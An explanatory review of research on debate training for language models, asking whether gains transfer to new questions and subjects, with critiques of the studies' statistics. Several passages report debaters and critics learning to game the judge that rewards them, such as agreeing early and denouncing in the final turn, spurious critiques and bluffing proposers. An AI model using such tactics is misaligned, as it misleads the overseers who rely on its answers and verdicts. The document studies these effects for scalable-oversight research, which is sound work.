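# Do skills learned in debate training carry over to other kinds of question?

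## What debate training teaches and what counts as transfer

Debate training is a way of training language models in which two models, usually copies of the same one, argue about the answer to a question and a judge decides who has the better case. The debater the judge favours earns the higher reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for questions too hard for a person to check unaided. They reasoned that someone who could never find the flaw in an answer might still recognise it once an opponent had pointed it out. Researchers have since run it almost entirely on questions whose answers they already know, since otherwise they could not easily tell whether it worked, but they hope to use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Whether a model learns anything from the first kind of question that is useful for the second is an empirical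 question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as useful.

### The training loop

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues described in 2018, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument ends, rather than survey every fact about Alaska and Bali. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments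 are needed to find out whether this holds in a given setting.

To train a model on the debate game, researchers have it play thousands of times and adjust it after each batch of games. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their trained debaters raised a judge's accuracy by about four percentage points.

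1. Take a question with two candidate answers and assign one answer to each copy of the model.
2. Each copy writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.
3. A judge model reads the four speeches and gives a probability that each side is right.
4. That probability is the reward. A debate that leaves the judge 80 percent confident in a debater's answer is worth 0.8 to that debater.
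5. To learn which speeches earn more, sample two alternatives at each of a debater's turns, play both out to the end, and average the rewards along each branch.
6. Update the model so that the better speech of each pair becomes more probable, then run fresh debates with the updated model.

The debater always argues against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as the debater does. This method, called self-play, also produced superhuman programs for chess and Go.

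Only the debater learns, while the judge normally stays fixed for the whole run. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts before the run, partly because the original model sided with a lone arguer 72 percent of the time, and then kept it fixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a smaller public model as the judge, with no further training. In their game, a proposer writes a solution and a critic argues that it is wrong, with one model learning both roles. They sample the judge's verdict eight times and reward each role with its share of the verdicts, so if six favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They also had to cap the critic's text at between 50 and 150 words, because in early runs without a cap the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won on almost every question.

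After training, most of the apparatus goes in the bin. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first answer, and the 2018 proposal likewise stops at the opening answers. So if debate is a training method, the thing that has to carry over to new questions is the quality of that first answer. Skill at rebuttal could vanish entirely and nobody would mind. (Someone who wants to run live debates as a check on a model's work would mind very much.)

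The reward does not measure truth, and a debater can raise it by solving problems better, presenting evidence better, or exploiting the judge. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters used more evidence after training, quoting 96 percent more words from the source text than before. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), critics learned to exploit the judge by agreeing with a solution in their first turn and denouncing it in their last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

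These habits need not transfer equally well, and the bad ones may transfer best. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, models rewarded according to the answer key did much worse on new questions than on the ones they had trained on. Only a small gap opened for models rewarded by the judge alone, with no critic. They guess that a judge's blind spots are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skill is tied to particular kinds of problem.

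### Consultancy and cooperative debate

The standard comparison for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and the judge does not know which. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made models more persuasive without training them, by sampling many arguments and keeping the ones a second model rated most convincing. They found that the judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

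Arnesen and colleagues added a stronger comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge sees a case for each answer but neither side sees the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from the debaters having seen each other's arguments, either in training or during the debate itself. In their tests, judges were right 77 percent of the time with debate and 75 percent with double consultancy, which suggests that judges were helped mostly by seeing both sides' evidence.

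The meaning of "consultancy" has changed a little. In Wells and colleagues' mathematics runs, the consultant chooses which answer to defend and is never assigned a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues use the same arrangement but call it reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Consultancy is a test of the judge when the consultant must argue for a false answer half the time, but a rival training method when the consultant picks its own answer.

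In cooperative debate, several copies of a model exchange answers and reasons, then revise them to try to agree on a better answer. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* rightly distinguishes this from debate in which models try to convince a judge. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes cooperative training. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a grader scored the trained model's critiques at 4.26, against 3.94 for a model that had received ordinary reinforcement learning. The same work includes a case in which discussion led more copies to a wrong answer because longer reasoning accompanied it. Results like these bear on whether models can learn to use each other's reasoning, but they are weak evidence about adversarial debate, where one participant is rewarded for making the other look wrong.

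### The two usual tasks

Most of the earlier studies use QuALITY, a set of 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words). In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had question writers read each text in full first, then gave other people 45 seconds to find the answers. The HARD subset, about half the total, contains the questions that most of these hurried readers got wrong. Readers with unlimited time answered 93.5 percent of all questions correctly, and 89.1 percent of those in HARD.

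Debate researchers keep two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the parts they quote. In one of Arnesen and colleagues' debates, the question is why a family is travelling together. One side quotes a character who looks forward to having lots of children in a new settlement, the other quotes a grandfather talking about his hundred million dollars, and the judge must weigh the quotations without the story. In Khan and colleagues' version, software checks each quotation against the text and marks it verified or unverified. Their language-model judge scored 48 percent with no help, which is about chance, and a judge with the full text scored 92.5 percent, leaving a gap of 44.5 points that debate could help close.

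Newer studies tend to use competition mathematics. The judge sees everything the debaters see, and the debaters' advantage is supposed to be greater ability. Kenton and colleagues used problems resembling those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their judge solved about two thirds of the problems alone, and the debater surpassed that rate early in training. Wells and colleagues used the harder levels of an older collection called MATH. Both studies used the answer key only to measure the result, never to calculate the debaters' reward.

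Skills learned in debate training may not carry over to other kinds of question. Learning to find revealing quotations in a hidden text is of no obvious use in algebra, where there is no such text. Khan and colleagues limit their claims to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, since otherwise the dishonest side could invent another story.

### Five things that can change between training and test

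The least demanding test of transfer uses new questions from the same source. Kenton and colleagues split their problems at random into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other. Pang and colleagues divided QuALITY so that few question writers appear in more than one part. This makes the test slightly harder than a random split, because a model gains little from learning one writer's habits.

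Researchers can also keep the questions and change the judge, to test whether the debater has learned to argue or has learned one judge's weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates under the judge used in training with win rates under a model that had played no part in training. The two sets of win rates correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The result for debaters is encouraging, but both judges came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and related models may well share weaknesses.

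Most people take transfer to mean training on one subject and testing on another, such as mathematics and then law. According to Quanta Magazine, Irving asks in what way the debaters know more than the judge. In a hidden-text debate they have read something the judge has not, while in mathematics they reason better. A test on a new subject may therefore change two things at once, the subject and the kind of advantage the debaters have over the judge.

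The answer format affects what debaters practise. QuALITY debaters defend whichever option they are assigned, so they practise advocacy but not choosing an answer. A proposer in mathematics writes its own answer and then has to defend it. Converting one format to the other is not straightforward. When Wells and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers freely, the two often reached essentially the same solution and then argued over details, which is partly why they settled on one proposer and one critic.

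Finally, the new questions may have no answer key. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected, according to Quanta Magazine, that the early tests all had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions don't. The extreme case is a conceptual question, which has no accessible true answer and no agreed method for settling it. Training can still run on such questions, because the reward comes from the judge either way, but researchers lose their means of telling whether it did any good. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the true answer. But that measures agreement with the stronger judge, which a debater could earn by exploiting faults that the two judges share.

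Kenton and colleagues call the step to questions without a key the most critical one still open.

### Win rate, judge accuracy and proposal accuracy

Win rate is how often the judge picks a given debater's answer. If two debaters meet on $N$ questions and the judge sides with the first of them on $W_1$, Khan and colleagues define the first debater's win rate as

$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_1}{N}$$

and then swap the sides and average, because some answers are easier to defend than others. It needs no answer key. In a proposer–critic game the proposer's win rate is simply the share of its solutions that the judge accepts.

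Judge accuracy is how often the judge reaches the correct verdict after reading the arguments. Proposal accuracy is how often the answer a debater puts forward is correct. When sides are assigned, proposal accuracy is uninformative because it stays at 50 percent however good the debaters become, since one always defends the right answer and the other the wrong one.

The three can diverge. Suppose a proposer answers 100 mathematics questions, a critic attacks each answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The figures below are invented.

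| | Correct proposals | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Proposal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Proposer learns to bluff | 60 | 58 | 32 | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| Critic learns to find real errors | 60 | 55 | 5 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Proposer improves, critic learns to bluff | 75 | 35 | 5 | 40% | 55% | 75% |

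Only the win rate has gone up in the second row, only judge accuracy in the third, and only proposal accuracy in the last. Wells and colleagues saw roughly the pattern in the last row. Proposals kept getting better, but harsh and spurious critiques led the judge to reject more and more of the correct ones.

Kenton and colleagues measure the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Write $a$ and $b$ for the numbers of correct and wrong proposals that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ for the numbers of correct and wrong ones that it rejects. Then

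$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores about zero on this measure, even if 75 percent of proposals are right and it could get close to 75 percent accuracy by accepting nearly all of them.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* puts proposal accuracy first, because the purpose of debate as a training method is to produce a model that gives better answers. Judge accuracy matters most to someone who wants a judge to label data. A gain in judge accuracy on QuALITY and a gain in proposal accuracy on mathematics are therefore not measurements of the same skill.

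### The retained share

A natural way to put a number on transfer is to compare what a model gains on task B after training on A with what it would have gained by training on B itself:

$$R = \frac{\text{score on B after training on A} - \text{score on B untrained}}{\text{score on B after training on B} - \text{score on B untrained}}$$

Suppose a debater answers 50 percent of physics questions correctly before training, 65 percent after debate training on physics, and 56 percent after debate training on mathematics instead. Then R is 6/15, or 0.4, so training on mathematics produced two fifths of the gain that training on physics did.

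The figure is imprecise. With 400 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the errors are independent. The six-point gain could then plausibly be anything from −1 to 13 points, and R could be anything from just below zero to nearly 0.9, before accounting for noise in the denominator.

Small denominators are a worse problem, because a small change in one accuracy can then change the result a lot. Kenton and colleagues report a related formula, the "performance gap recovered", which measures how much debate closes the accuracy gap between training on a judge's verdict alone and training on the answer key. (Training on the key is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.) Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 with debate and 77.3 with the key,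 so debate recovered 45 percent of a gap of less than five points. Replacing debate's average with the lower end of its 95 percent interval reduces the result to about 23 percent. Replacing the RLVR figure, which comes from a single run, with the lower end of its interval raises the result to about 66 percent.

R means little when scores are near the ceiling. If the untrained model scores 94 and both kinds of training raise it to 96, R is 1, but the test has shown almost nothing. R can also be positive when training fails. If training on A and training on B both make the model worse at B, dividing one loss by the other gives a positive share. Stopping training on B too early also inflates R, because it shrinks the gain that R is divided by. Reports of R should therefore include the three scores used to calculate it.

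### What a claim of transfer has to rule out

The first comparison is with the untrained model, run in the same format and with the same amount of computation at test time. The format has to match because it can raise scores without any training. In *Agon* (2026), a study in which two models compete on hard mathematics, letting two untrained models refine each other's answers already raised the score a little. Competitive training reached about 1.8 times the score of that untrained pair at an equal budget. Comparing against the pair, rather than against a single untrained model answering once, isolates the effect of training. Arcadia Alignment controlled for computation by giving a lone proposer as many thinking tokens as the longest debate used, and on formal proofs the extra thinking helped more than the debate did.

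A comparison model that has had the same amount of ordinary training is just as necessary. If a debater trained on mathematics gets better at law, the cause may be that any reinforcement learning on mathematics, with or without debate, makes it a more careful reasoner. Matching the number of training steps may not match the amount of training. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate for stability, and only half of each batch went to improving solutions, so equal numbers of steps would have put debate at a disadvantage. If the claim is that adversarial training in particular caused the improvement, there should also be a run against a critic that never learns, a control that Wells and colleagues list as missing from their own study.

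Formatting can also account for a surprising amount of a measured gain. An automatic checker reads the final answer from a fixed place, often a box at the end of the solution. Suppose an untrained model solves 60 problems out of 100 but puts only 52 of those answers in that place. Any training that penalises a missing box, as Kenton and colleagues' does, could add eight points without teaching any mathematics. Their debate and single-player runs face the same penalty, so comparing those two is fairly safe, but comparing either with the untrained model is not. The remedy is to regrade the trained and untrained models with a checker that accepts the answer wherever it appears, or at least to count the unreadable answers before and after training. Transfer studies need this check more than most because the box is the same in every subject, so a gain that came entirely from learning to use it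 would carry over almost perfectly, with a retained share close to 1.

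## Debaters tested on the kind of question they were trained on

Most controlled experiments on debate training test the debater on new questions from the same source as the training questions. A good score shows that the model has learned more than the answers to its training questions, but not how much more. The gain on these tests, which is the denominator of the retained share, has been small so far. The earlier experiments use QuALITY and measure judge accuracy, while those from 2026 use competition mathematics and mainly measure proposal accuracy.

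### Self-play on QuALITY

Anthropic was the first to try this, and in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan set out to learn whether models at the level of Claude 2, then the company's main model, were good enough for debate research. The team planned to show a benefit without training, then strengthen the debaters with reinforcement learning, and finally train a debater and a judge together. They used QuALITY questions and hid the passage from the judge. Slides from *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023) describe a simple format in which each debater wrote one long argument.

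Arnesen and colleagues report that Anthropic's debate training did not significantly raise judge accuracy. They contrast that work with their own, for which they made the training details and baselines public. Without those details from Anthropic, the null result is hard to interpret. The one-turn format probably does not explain it, because Arnesen and colleagues later saw judge accuracy rise in their own one-turn debates.

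They started with Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, in a version that can take in a whole story at once. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from human debaters and the rest from GPT-4-Turbo. They then used self-play on 1,252 questions from QuALITY's training set, with six pairs of alternative speeches for each question. They collected pairs twice, the second time with the improved model, and trained on all of them.

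The usual way to learn from such pairs, direct preference optimisation, uses only the fact that one speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. Suppose the judge's final confidence in the debater's side averages $r_0$ after one speech and $r_1$ after the other. The model should then prefer the first speech with probability

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_0 - r_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

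where they set $\gamma$ to 7. With confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 the target is an 80 percent preference for the first speech. With 0.62 and 0.60 it is only 53 percent, so a speech that was hardly better has little influence. Debaters trained this way beat debaters trained on bare wins and losses.

The test set was 433 questions from the HARD part of QuALITY's validation set. Some of the human debates that the model had learned to imitate were about validation stories, so Arnesen and colleagues dropped questions that had appeared in those debates or shared a story with one that had. The debater therefore had to argue about stories it had not seen in debate training. Almost everything else was the same as in training. The questions came from the same collection and had two options, and the judge that had supplied the reward decided the debates, still without seeing the text. That judge had learned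 from human verdicts on QuALITY debates, so it was also tested on the kind of question it was trained on.

Self-play made the model better at winning debates. The version that had only imitated speeches won 31 percent of its debates against other checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), while the final version won 67 percent. When the two debated each other, the final version won 82.5 percent of the time. The judge was also right four percentage points more often when it read the final version's debates. The consultants became more persuasive too, convincing the judge about half the time, up from 36 percent, but the judge became no more accurate.

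### How solid the four points are

Arnesen and colleagues give p < 10⁻⁶ for the four-point gain, which means that if training had no effect, a difference this large would turn up less than once in a million experiments. That is hard to square with 433 questions. At an accuracy near 77 percent, one score on 433 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{433}} \approx 0.020$$

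or 2.0 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The gain is then only 1.4 standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.16.

Both versions of the debater faced the same questions, so the two scores aren't independent, and a paired test can take advantage of that. But a paired test doesn't support the figure either. Four percent of 433 is about 17 questions. In the best possible case, the judge changed its verdict on only those 17, each time from wrong to right. Then p is about 1 in 65,000, the chance of 17 coin tosses all landing the same way. If the judge instead went from wrong to right on 37 questions and from right to wrong on 20, which seems more realistic, p is about 0.03.

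So the published figure must rest on more than one verdict per question at two checkpoints. Arnesen and colleagues don't name the test, but in an appendix they report a significant relationship between debater skill and accuracy. This suggests they fitted a trend across many checkpoints, perhaps with several debates per question. If all the debates were independent, a four-point difference would reach a p-value of one in a million with about 5,300 debates per checkpoint, or a dozen per question. Running a dozen debates about one story is sensible and shows more precisely how well debate works on that story, but the twelve debates are not independent pieces of evidence about debate in general.

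The most likely interpretation, which is partly guesswork, is that training helped on these 433 questions but that its effect on a new set is much less certain. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about −2 to +10 points for the difference between them.

Small gains on the kind of question debaters were trained on also make transfer harder to measure. If half of a four-point gain carried over to another task with a similar starting accuracy, then to have an 80 percent chance of detecting those two points, a study with independent scores would need about 7,000 test questions per condition, which is more than all of QuALITY contains.

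### What the trained debaters had learned

The clearest change was in the use of evidence. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words, while the consultants used 70 percent fewer quotes, though the consultants' figure is noisy and barely significant. By the end, 98 percent of what a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because debaters face an opponent. Repetition and unsupported claims work about equally well for true and false answers, but they look weak beside a speech with evidence.

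Refutation, however, hardly mattered, although it was the main reason Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work. The trained debaters wrote what looked like rebuttals, but judges did almost as well with double consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate models for single-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, and judges were just as accurate as with two turns.

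The one-turn experiment also isolates the effect of the training, because a judge reading a one-turn debate sees two speeches written independently, exactly as in double consultancy. The only difference is that the debaters were rewarded for beating a rival speech, and the consultants for convincing a judge who saw one speech alone. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with both kinds of transcript. From the halfway point on, they were more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant except against the last consultancy checkpoint. So training against a rival made the speeches more useful even where rebuttal was impossible. If these debaters have a skill that carries over, it is more likely the habit of backing up claims than skill at cross-examination.

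Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the benefit was confined to easy questions. Before self-play, they asked the debater which of the two answers it would rather defend. It chose the right one on 66 percent of the questions, which they counted as easy, and they counted the rest as hard. The table gives judge accuracy for each group. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates a consultant for each answer separately and the experimenters average the ratings.

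| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Almost all of debate's lead over double consultancy comes from the hard questions. That is encouraging, because people want to use debate on questions that are hard for the model. But the hard group contains only about 150 questions, so its 3.7-point lead could easily be noise. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill in both groups, which is better evidence that the training did more than improve the presentation of answers the model could already produce. Both groups come from QuALITY, however, and Arnesen and colleagues note that untrained debate has helped more with reading comprehension than with other kinds of reasoning.

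### A judge that played no part in training

The experiment's only real test of transfer kept the questions but replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen and colleagues conclude from this that the debaters may have learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned what happened to work on one judge.

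That may well be right, but a correlation is a weak way to measure it, because it shows whether two judges rank the checkpoints alike but not how large the differences are. If win rates ran from 31 to 67 percent with the training judge and only from 46 to 54 percent with GPT-4o, the correlation could still be 0.98, though most of the advantage would have disappeared. The checkpoints also come from one training run, in which later versions are generally better, so there are few independent points to correlate.

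The judge may also explain the lower figure for consultants. If the untrained GPT-4o judge sided with consultants as readily as GPT-4-Turbo did before fine-tuning, it would have accepted weak and strong ones alike, and their win rates would correlate poorly whatever they had learned. This tendency would matter less in a debate, because the judge can't agree with both sides.

More important, this test measured how often debaters won, not how accurately GPT-4o judged. GPT-4o also preferred the trained debaters, but the case for debate training depends on whether reading their arguments would have made it more accurate.

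### Prompts evolved for persuasion or for truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) evolved a model's instructions without changing its weights. The method, DebateQD, starts with 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One deception prompt is just "You lie". The prompts compete in debates about QuALITY stories. DebateQD then drops the worse half of each family, and a language model writes new variants of the survivors. The exception is "inept persuasion", a control family that keeps its losers. After 20 generations, the researchers test the 15 highest-rated prompts on unseen questions.

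They ran this process with two different goals. When the goal was persuasion, each prompt earned a rating for winning debates, as chess players do. When the goal was truth, two prompts worked as a team and earned a rating for leading the judge to the correct answer. Both ratings use the Elo formula, in which the expected chance of success is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}$$

For persuasion, $R$ is one prompt's rating and $R_{\text{opp}}$ is its rival's. For truth, $R$ is the team's rating and $R_{\text{opp}}$ is the question's difficulty. The debate rules and the models stayed the same. Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, was used as debater, judge and prompt writer, in sizes of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

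The main result is the gap in judge accuracy between the questions used during evolution and unseen ones. A positive number in the table means the prompts did better on the questions they evolved on. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points, first for persuasion and then for truth.

| Training questions | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
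| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion has the lower gap in ten of the twelve cells, and Reedi and colleagues argue that competition to persuade produces more transferable reasoning. Their headline figure, a gap 13.9 points smaller, comes from the 7B model with three training questions and three test questions. With 100 questions, persuasion's advantage is 0.6 points at 7B and 3.2 at 72B, while truth has a 1.6-point advantage at 32B. The confidence intervals are of little use for judging these differences, because they appear to reflect variation among the 15 selected prompts but not the chance assignment of questions to each set. One gap is −7.1, which means the prompts did better on the three unseen questions than on the ones they evolved on, probably because the unseen questions happened to be easier.

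A more basic problem with the comparison is that selection alone could produce the smaller gap for persuasion, even if persuasion taught nothing that transfers. Suppose that every truth team leads the judge to the right answer 70 percent of the time. On three questions, about a third of the teams will get a perfect score by luck. If only those teams are kept, their accuracy is 100 percent on the training questions but 70 percent on new ones, a gap of 30 points. Selection for persuasion depends on who wins the debate, which is less closely tied to accuracy on the training questions, so it would produce a smaller gap. Accuracy on unseen questions is the better comparison, and there Reedi and colleagues claim only that persuasion often matches or exceeds truth.

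They also found that prompts with higher persuasion ratings led to more accurate judges on unseen questions, with a correlation of 0.89 for the 7B model trained on ten questions. That supports the idea that more persuasive debaters also inform judges better, at least in this setting. But the correlation covers all the prompt families, including the deliberately bad prompts, and a cluster of very bad prompts can produce a high correlation on its own.

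The unseen questions belong to the same task as the training questions. Reedi and colleagues chose both sets with the same filters, taking only HARD questions, one per article, and starting with the shortest articles. The debaters again read a text that the judge could not see, and the judge was the same model. The evolved prompts would be easy to test on other tasks, since the prompt writer had instructions to produce advice for debates on many topics. One typical surviving prompt instructs the debater to present itself as the leading authority, which is as easy to do in a debate about tax law as in one about a short story. Reedi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one family of models on one benchmark.

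### Competition mathematics

The mathematics experiments mainly measure proposal accuracy, on which a proposer that has merely become more convincing gains nothing.

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Their training and test problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH. Proposal accuracy on the held-out problems rose in every run, including those in which the critic learned to raise spurious objections. With the weak judge, the debate-trained proposer's accuracy fell between that of a proposer trained alone and that of one trained on the answer key. With Qwen3 itself as the judge, which could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, the runs reached similar accuracy. All of these results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues say they put more work into the debate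 prompts than into those for the lone proposer.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that a model whose reasoning is limited in length can raise its score by learning to reason more briefly. Wells and colleagues limited Qwen3 to 768 tokens of reasoning (under 600 words), which Kenton and colleagues think was because it could already solve most of these problems. Learning to be brief would probably help in any subject with the same limit, but it would be little evidence of whether debate teaches mathematics.

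Kenton and colleagues avoided this by using harder problems and a model that still had room to improve. They split the problems at random, so the test questions were about as similar to the training questions as unseen questions can be. The judge, working alone, solved 65.6 percent of the training half and 66.7 percent of the test half, so the two halves were about equally hard.

The model began slightly below the judge's own 66.7 percent. Training against the judge alone raised it to a peak of 72.6 percent on the validation half, a gain of about six points. Adding the critic raised it to 74.7 percent, still below RLVR's 77.3. A transfer study that compared a debate-trained model only with the untrained one would therefore mostly measure the gain from training against the judge alone.

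Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 percent. They admit that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the four differed in their prompts and word limits. Each peak is the best point in a run, which they found using the answer key, and without a key nobody would know when to stop training. Their other finding is therefore more useful in practice. Accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on with debate, but fell with the judge alone.

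To check that both roles were learning, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer kept improving for about the first 40 percent of the run and the critic for about the first 25 percent. It is less clear whether the critic needs to learn. In preliminary runs, a critic that never learned did no better than having no critic at all, and they conclude that the two have to train together. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many arguments and keeping the best, and found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. The setups differ enough that both could be right. But if a fixed critic is enough, self-play would explain little of a proposer's gains on new questions.

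In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues separated finding an error from explaining it. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. When they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so and also performed reasonably well on validation problems. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. A critic could therefore still find errors in a new subject but do little to help the judge there.

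Rebuttal had more effect here than it did on QuALITY, but only with a weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. Letting the proposer answer the critic then brought accuracy nearly back to the level they had obtained with the normal judge. The extra turn did not help the normal judge. The value of a debating skill may therefore depend on what the judge can do unaided, which can change with the subject even if the judge stays the same.

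### Training reward and validation reward

In the same experiments, Kenton and colleagues compared the reward on training problems with the reward on validation problems. With RLVR, the model earned much more reward on the training problems. With a model judge, the difference was much smaller, whether or not there was a critic. This result isn't evidence of transfer, though it is easy to mistake for it. The researchers' only explanation so far is their guess about the judge's recurring blind spots.

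Part of the difference may be simple arithmetic. Let $q$ be the share of problems that the proposer solves, $a$ the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Leaving out penalties for format and length, the proposer's average reward is

$$r = qa + (1 - q)b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both sets of problems, the gap in reward is

$$r_{\text{train}} - r_{\text{val}} = (q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{val}})(a - b)$$

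With an answer key, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the whole gap in accuracy appears in the reward. In an invented case, the proposer solves 85 percent of the training problems and 75 percent of the validation problems, and the judge accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 70 percent of wrong ones. The rewards are then 0.87 and 0.85. The ten-point gap in accuracy shrinks to two points in reward because the judge accepts so many wrong solutions, and it would disappear if the judge accepted every solution.

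A model can therefore have a small reward gap and still generalise poorly in mathematics. In the runs on a fifth of the training set, the model trained against the judge alone had a small reward gap but got worse at solving validation problems. The gap in proposal accuracy is a better measure because it means the same thing under every kind of reward.

In DebateQD, Reedi and colleagues saw a smaller gap when they selected for persuasion than when they selected for truth, and took it as a sign of transferable reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also saw a smaller gap when they used a judge's reward instead of an answer key, but they worried that models might generalise their ways of fooling a judge more readily than their mathematics. The first gap is in judge accuracy and the second is in reward, so neither study refutes the other. But we can't tell from a smaller gap alone whether models are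 carrying over better reasoning or ways of fooling a judge.

The result supports at most a conditional guess about other domains. If the same judge assessed answers in law or history, a model might keep some of its ability to convince that judge, because the judge would have the same habits. Testing on a random split of mathematics problems can't show whether the model's answers would also be better. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble detecting persuasive but unsound arguments when a question has no objective answer. In their shorter account of the work, they say they chose competition mathematics largely because it let them check the results, and they leave less clear-cut tasks to future experiments.

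## Debate-trained models tested on other subjects and answer formats

Several groups have trained models to discuss one subject and then tested them on another. Most used cooperative debate and based the reward on an answer key or a majority vote among copies of the model, so the models had no judge to persuade.

The results are therefore only indirect evidence about adversarial debate. They can show whether a model that has practised comparing rival solutions in mathematics also gives better answers elsewhere. But the reward came from an answer key, which ignores how convincing a solution sounds. The models had no reason to learn to fool a judge, so the experiments can't show whether that habit would carry over too. Even if skills transfer well here, they may transfer poorly when a fallible judge supplies the reward.

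### Practising on disagreements in mathematics

*Learning from Self-Debate*, from the University of Maryland, presents a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. The training set is a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and training works like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. A solution earns +1 if its final answer matches the key and −1 otherwise.
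2. Problems on which all eight solutions earn the same reward drop out, because comparing them teaches nothing.
3. For the remaining problems, the method picks two solutions, either at random or so that they give the two most common answers.
4. The model sees one solution as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. Its instructions are to find where they conflict, explain which steps are wrong, and then defend its answer or switch.
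5. The second-round answers also earn +1 or −1 from the key, and the model learns from both rounds together.

When the pair consists of the two most common answers, the method shuffles them. The most common answer is more likely to be right, so if it always came first, a model could do well by choosing the first solution without reading either.

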